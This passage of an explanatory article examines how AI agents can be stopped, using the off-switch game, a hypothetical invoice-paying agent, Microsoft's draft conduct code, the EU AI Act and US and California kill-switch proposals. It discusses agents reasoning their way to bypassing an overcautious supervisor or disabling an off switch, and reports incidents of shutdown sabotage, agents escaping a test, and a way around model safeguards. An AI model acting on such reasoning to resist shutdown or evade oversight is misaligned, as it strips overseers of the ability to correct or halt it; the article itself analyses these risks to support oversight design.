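An agent has a reason to bypass a supervisor who refuses good actions. Suppose the action is good with probability 0.8, so that acting without asking is worth 4 and deferring to the same inattentive supervisor is worth about 4.5. If that supervisor also refuses a tenth of the good actions, the value of deferring falls to about 3.7, and the agent does better by not asking. Sometimes that would be right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't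 let the child switch it off. The danger is that an overconfident agent will treat a competent adult the same way.

For an agent whose belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ²*, they derive:

*Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)*

Here *π(U)* is the probability that the supervisor allows an action of value *U*, and *π′* is the rate at which that probability rises with *U*. *C* is the event that the supervisor overrides the agent's best guess. The first term favours deferring when the agent is unsure and the supervisor is more likely to allow better actions. The second is the expected loss if the overrides were random.

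Developers can't simply make an agent as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants produces less value, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### Objections to the game

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the assumptions about human error and normally distributed beliefs typically unrealistic. It works out the agent's choice for any pattern of beliefs and errors and finds that the choice depends on only five statistics. The error model matters in practice because it can't describe a supervisor who blocks 13.6% of bad actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, and their formula implies that a supervisor blocks any bad action more than half the time.

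The original game also leaves out cases where the supervisor knows less than the agent, which *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) addresses. Suppose the invoice agent has read a letter confirming a supplier's new bank account, but the supervisor sees only an unfamiliar account number and would sensibly refuse the payment. If the agent is sure the payment is good, its best choice in the model is to pay without asking. But the letter may be forged, which is why the wholesaler wants approval for new accounts.

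Deference may also be temporary. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the agent in their game can learn what the supervisor wants only from the supervisor's decision. If it had another source, it might gain by disabling the switch, learning what it needs and then deciding for itself. An article on the website Arbital describes a related "problem of fully updated deference", in which an agent's uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to defer once it has learned all it can.

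The objection most relevant to the wholesaler is that an agent may be certain about something it has wrong. An agent that has confidently misread kronor as euros expects to gain nothing by deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the effects of such faulty models, and games with more than one decision, to future work. The game is better read as an argument for a way of designing agents than as a description of current ones, since developers don't build language models around an explicit estimate of what each action is worth to a supervisor.

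### What developers ask of their models

Tests have found that many models comply with being stopped but that some don't always do so.

Developers have begun to write rules for how their models should respond to interruption. Microsoft AI published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own MAI models in September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), the models must respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down. They must not expand their own access, hide records of their actions from human auditors, or continue autonomous work after their authorisation expires. Companies that use the models can customise much of their behaviour but can't switch off these requirements.

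The draft also says that a model should fail a task if completing it would break a rule, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* adds that any violation counts as a failure. If Microsoft scores training runs this way, an agent would gain nothing by finishing a job after someone has told it to stop. This would partly remove the incentive that Orseau and Armstrong describe, though a model could still score higher by avoiding situations in which people tend to stop it.

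InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes a Microsoft test scenario in which the model has to stop a file transfer without reversing the completed steps on its own initiative. The same rule would suit the invoice agent. If it responded to "stop" by withdrawing forty payment orders, it would make forty more changes that nobody had approved, and some of those orders might be correct.

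InfoCom also reports that the examples in the draft's appendix are synthetic conversations. A conversation can show whether a model agrees to stop, but testing whether an agent actually stops requires giving it tools and a task that is already under way.

Microsoft has not yet trained any models on the code. It opened a six-week consultation and plans to publish a revised version before the end of the year, to guide development from 2027.

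### Why the stop has to be enforced outside the model

Training can fail to make a model follow a written rule, and even a model that usually complies may break the rule in a situation its developer never tested. An instruction given during a run is even less reliable, as the OpenClaw inbox deletion showed. Microsoft seems to accept that written rules have limits. WAM's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the code also informs its technical controls and monitoring systems.

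Even a perfectly obedient model can't halt a sub-agent it has lost contact with or recall a settled payment.

Neither theory removes the need for enforcement. In Orseau and Armstrong's scheme, the software imposes the interruption and does not need the agent's consent. Their result concerns what the agent learns from being stopped, and it assumes that the stop works. In the off-switch game, the agent can bypass the supervisor, and whether it does depends on its estimates of how good the action is and how reliable the supervisor's judgement is, both of which can be wrong.

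A gate outside the model, such as SoundGate, removes that choice if every side effect has to pass through it. In the example with the overcautious supervisor, the agent can then only defer, which is worth about 3.7, or do nothing, which is worth 0. If the agent's estimates are right, the wholesaler gives up roughly 250 euros per action compared with letting the agent act freely. If they are wrong, as in the kronor example, the supervisor can still refuse the payment.

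Training is still useful alongside the gate, because a model trained to accept refusals is less likely to keep looking for ways around them.

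## Who may stop an agent, and what does the law require?

Even when a stop is enforced outside the model, someone with the authority to order it must do so. At the wholesaler, that person is the head of accounts payable. But the first person to notice the kronor error may be a clerk at a Swedish supplier, who opens an email promising ten times the amount due. The clerk can reply to the email but can't stop the agent.

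### Five parties with partial control

| Party | What it may stop | What it may lack |
|---|---|---|
| User or supervisor | The runs they are responsible for | Access to other teams' agents and to outside systems |
| Deploying organisation, such as the wholesaler | All its own agents, credentials and schedules | Control over requests that outsiders have accepted |
| Tool or cloud provider | Its own service to that customer | Knowledge of whether an unusual action is a mistake |
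| Model developer | The model's output, for one customer or for all | Knowledge of the customer's business, and control over copies that others run |
| Public authority | Whatever a statute or court allows | Direct access to the systems |

Perez asks four questions about any stop: what can be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts. The answers often involve different people. The supplier's clerk has the evidence but can't control the agent, while the model's developer could cut off the agent but has no reason to find a payment of 48,200 euros suspicious.

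People may also fail to use a power they have. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026 and got caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone was allowed to press. He died ten days later. A colleague who sees odd payments in the batch may hesitate for longer, because stopping the agent could delay everyone's payment.

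The wholesaler could let anyone in the finance department pause the agent and promise in writing that nobody will get into trouble for a mistaken pause. It could also put a phone number in the agent's emails that reaches someone who can pause it.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current protocols can show that an agent had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for its actions. Courts have to work that out afterwards. In a 2024 Canadian case cited in the paper, a tribunal rejected an airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The wholesaler should expect to be held responsible for its agent's emails in the same way.

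Blycha and colleagues also argue from negligence law that a responsible director couldn't approve an agent without a way to revoke its authority, because published incidents have made the harm foreseeable. If they are right, a company may need a working way to stop its agents even where no AI law requires one.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez had two language models from competing companies classify roughly 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The models worked independently under rules fixed in advance. Of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis, roughly 80% involved no stop.

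When a stop was possible but didn't happen, what was missing depended on the kind of harm. With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, someone usually had a practical way to intervene, but nobody had clear authority to do so. With physical harms and agentic systems, the technical means to intervene were mostly missing. A law that only gives an official the power to order a stop would therefore help more with deepfakes than with agents.

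The 80% figure doesn't show how often people fail to stop an agent in time. A database of reported harms will contain few cases where someone stopped a system before it did damage, so it probably makes successful stops look rarer than they are. Some harms are also over before anyone could react. The coding is uncertain too, because two language models can make the same mistake, and deciding whether a stop was possible means guessing what would have happened if someone had tried. The contrast between kinds of harm is more useful than the overall percentage, though it relies on the same guesses.

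Perez also surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping. None fully explains how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve or when the system may run again. South Korea, for example, provides for an emergency shutdown, but only at an agency's request.

The figure of seven out of forty understates what governments can do, because the survey includes voluntary and private documents and leaves out general law. An authority may be able to stop a system under product safety, fraud or export rules that do not mention AI.

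### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI to design systems that people can oversee. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to intervene or to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The Act doesn't define a safe state for each kind of system. For the invoice agent, it could sensibly mean being halted at a safe interrupt boundary.

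The Act treats a system as high-risk mainly if it is used in a listed area, such as hiring, credit scoring, education, policing or critical infrastructure, or if it is a safety component in a regulated product. Paying supplier invoices is not on the list, so Article 14 probably doesn't cover the wholesaler's agent. It could cover an agent that rejects job applicants.

Article 26 also requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which rules out a supervisor who can only watch. These organisations must suspend use if they have reason to consider that the system presents a risk as the Act defines it. Perez objects that the Act leaves open who may order the suspension, on what evidence, and when use may resume. National authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a risky system, but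 these powers apply to products on the market and would be slow to stop an agent that is already sending payments.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to safety components from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 at the latest for safety components. Amendments may have changed these dates, so companies should check the Act's current consolidated text before relying on them.

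### Two bills in the US Congress

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. Its text, dated 13 July, covers AI systems whose training used computing power worth more than $100 million. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to:

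- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules. It would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

The department could order a company to act once it determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. Such incidents include sabotage of a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring system, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. They also include a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which, read literally, could describe many small failures. The order would have to be proportionate, and the company would carry it out. Anadolu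 Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill would give officials no direct access to the company's servers.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day.

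TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that lawmakers cited the July intrusion at Hugging Face in support of the bill. The bill might not have applied to that intrusion, because OpenAI's agents were taking part in an internal test and the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Lawyers could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing".

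Republican senator John Kennedy has proposed an AI Emergency Button Act. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), it would require advanced models sold in the United States to have a kill switch but let the companies decide whether to use it. Kennedy tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent on 16 September, but Rand Paul, another Republican, objected and proposed a committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy rejected that proposal as a delay.

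That objection blocked only the fast route. Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

### California's order and what followed

The executive order that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 18 September 2026 does not require an AI kill switch, although many headlines linked it to one. It told officials and outside experts to recommend changes to state law by 16 November, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) reports that one idea under study was a shutdown mechanism for the most advanced models, with an independent organisation regularly checking that it works. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of some powerful models to be able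 to shut them down.

The resulting recommendations go further than the order. Developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut them down, and would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. If a company refused to contain a dangerous system, the state could order a shutdown. A shutdown order would take effect immediately, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat.

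None of this is law yet. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom announced draft legislation on 23 November and wants lawmakers to pass it before he leaves office. Lawmakers return on 7 December. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

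### Stopping one agent or every copy of a model

The American proposals are mainly about models, whereas the wholesaler needs to stop one agent. The head of accounts payable can revoke that agent's access to the bank without affecting other companies' agents. If the developer shuts down the model, every agent that depends on it loses access at once, possibly halfway through a task.

A US government order led to a very broad stop in June 2026. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered it to bar all foreign nationals from that model and from the more restricted Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, Perez recounts, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a way around the model's safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic answered that the weakness was narrow and already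 known, and that nobody had shown any harm. Fable 5 didn't return worldwide until 1 July. An invoice agent built on it would have missed more than two weeks of payments unless the wholesaler could switch to another model.

The stop affected far more people than the order named, whether or not the government was right about the danger. This is a reason to be cautious about emergency powers, but also to require companies to be able to stop a model selectively. The House bill's requirement to suspend a single account or pattern of use would help.

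Supporters of mandatory stop capabilities can also point to Perez's finding that the technical means to stop agents are mostly missing, since nobody can build them during an emergency. A developer also loses revenue whenever it stops a popular model, so it may wait too long if the choice is entirely its own.

Paul objected in the Senate that an open-ended requirement could cover search engines and medical software, and he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into the analysis of prescriptions. The House bill's thresholds resolve much of this concern for small developers, but not for a hospital whose software runs on a covered model. Under the bill, the department must consider disruption to critical infrastructure, but customers get no compensation for a mistaken shutdown.

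Jason Rebholz, who runs a company that monitors agents, doubts that a universal switch could work. He told IT Brew that it would be like trying to shut down the internet globally, and recommends that companies control their own agents and defend against everyone else's. He is right about models whose weights anyone can download, since the developer can't switch off a copy on somebody else's computer. His objection is weaker for models that run only on servers the developer owns or rents.

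Requiring developers to have a selective stop is easier to defend than letting officials order a full shutdown. Developers can use a selective stop without waiting for the government, and a tested one is useful even if nobody ever issues an order. An official's power to order a stop matters mainly when the developer can't or won't act, which is roughly when California's experts would have officials use it.

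### Evidence, records and restarting

| Rule | What justifies a stop | When the system may restart |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duty to suspend use | Reason to consider that the system presents a risk | Not specified |
| House bill | A finding that a covered incident has occurred | Not specified |
| California's recommendations | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, or a serious risk of losing human control | After the state withdraws the order, once the imminent danger has passed |

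The House bill's test can be met only after an incident has happened. California's would allow earlier action, but it requires a prediction that the developer may dispute, as Anthropic did in June.

A stop can also destroy evidence of what went wrong. Killing the invoice agent's process loses whatever the harness hasn't saved, and a rollback may overwrite the faulty note in the agent's memory. The House bill would require the developer to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (its operating data). But for a wrong payment, the useful evidence is mostly in the wholesaler's logs, the agent's memory and the bank's records, and the bill doesn't require an ordinary business customer to keep any of these. The EU Act does require users of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Unless it needs to kill the agent immediately, the wholesaler should copy the agent's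 records before changing anything.

Restarting gets the least attention in these rules. The House bill lets a company contest an order but doesn't specify what the company must prove to have it lifted. In the Fable case, Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the known way around the safeguards, and access returned in stages. Perez calls this a structured reopening based on evidence, which current rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect.

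A company can set its own conditions for pausing and restarting an agent without waiting for a law. At the wholesaler, anyone in finance could pause the agent, but restarting it would require both the head of accounts payable and a colleague who has confirmed that the restart checks are complete. Restarting would have the stricter rule because doing it too early could send out another forty wrong payments, while a mistaken pause delays some payments until the next night.
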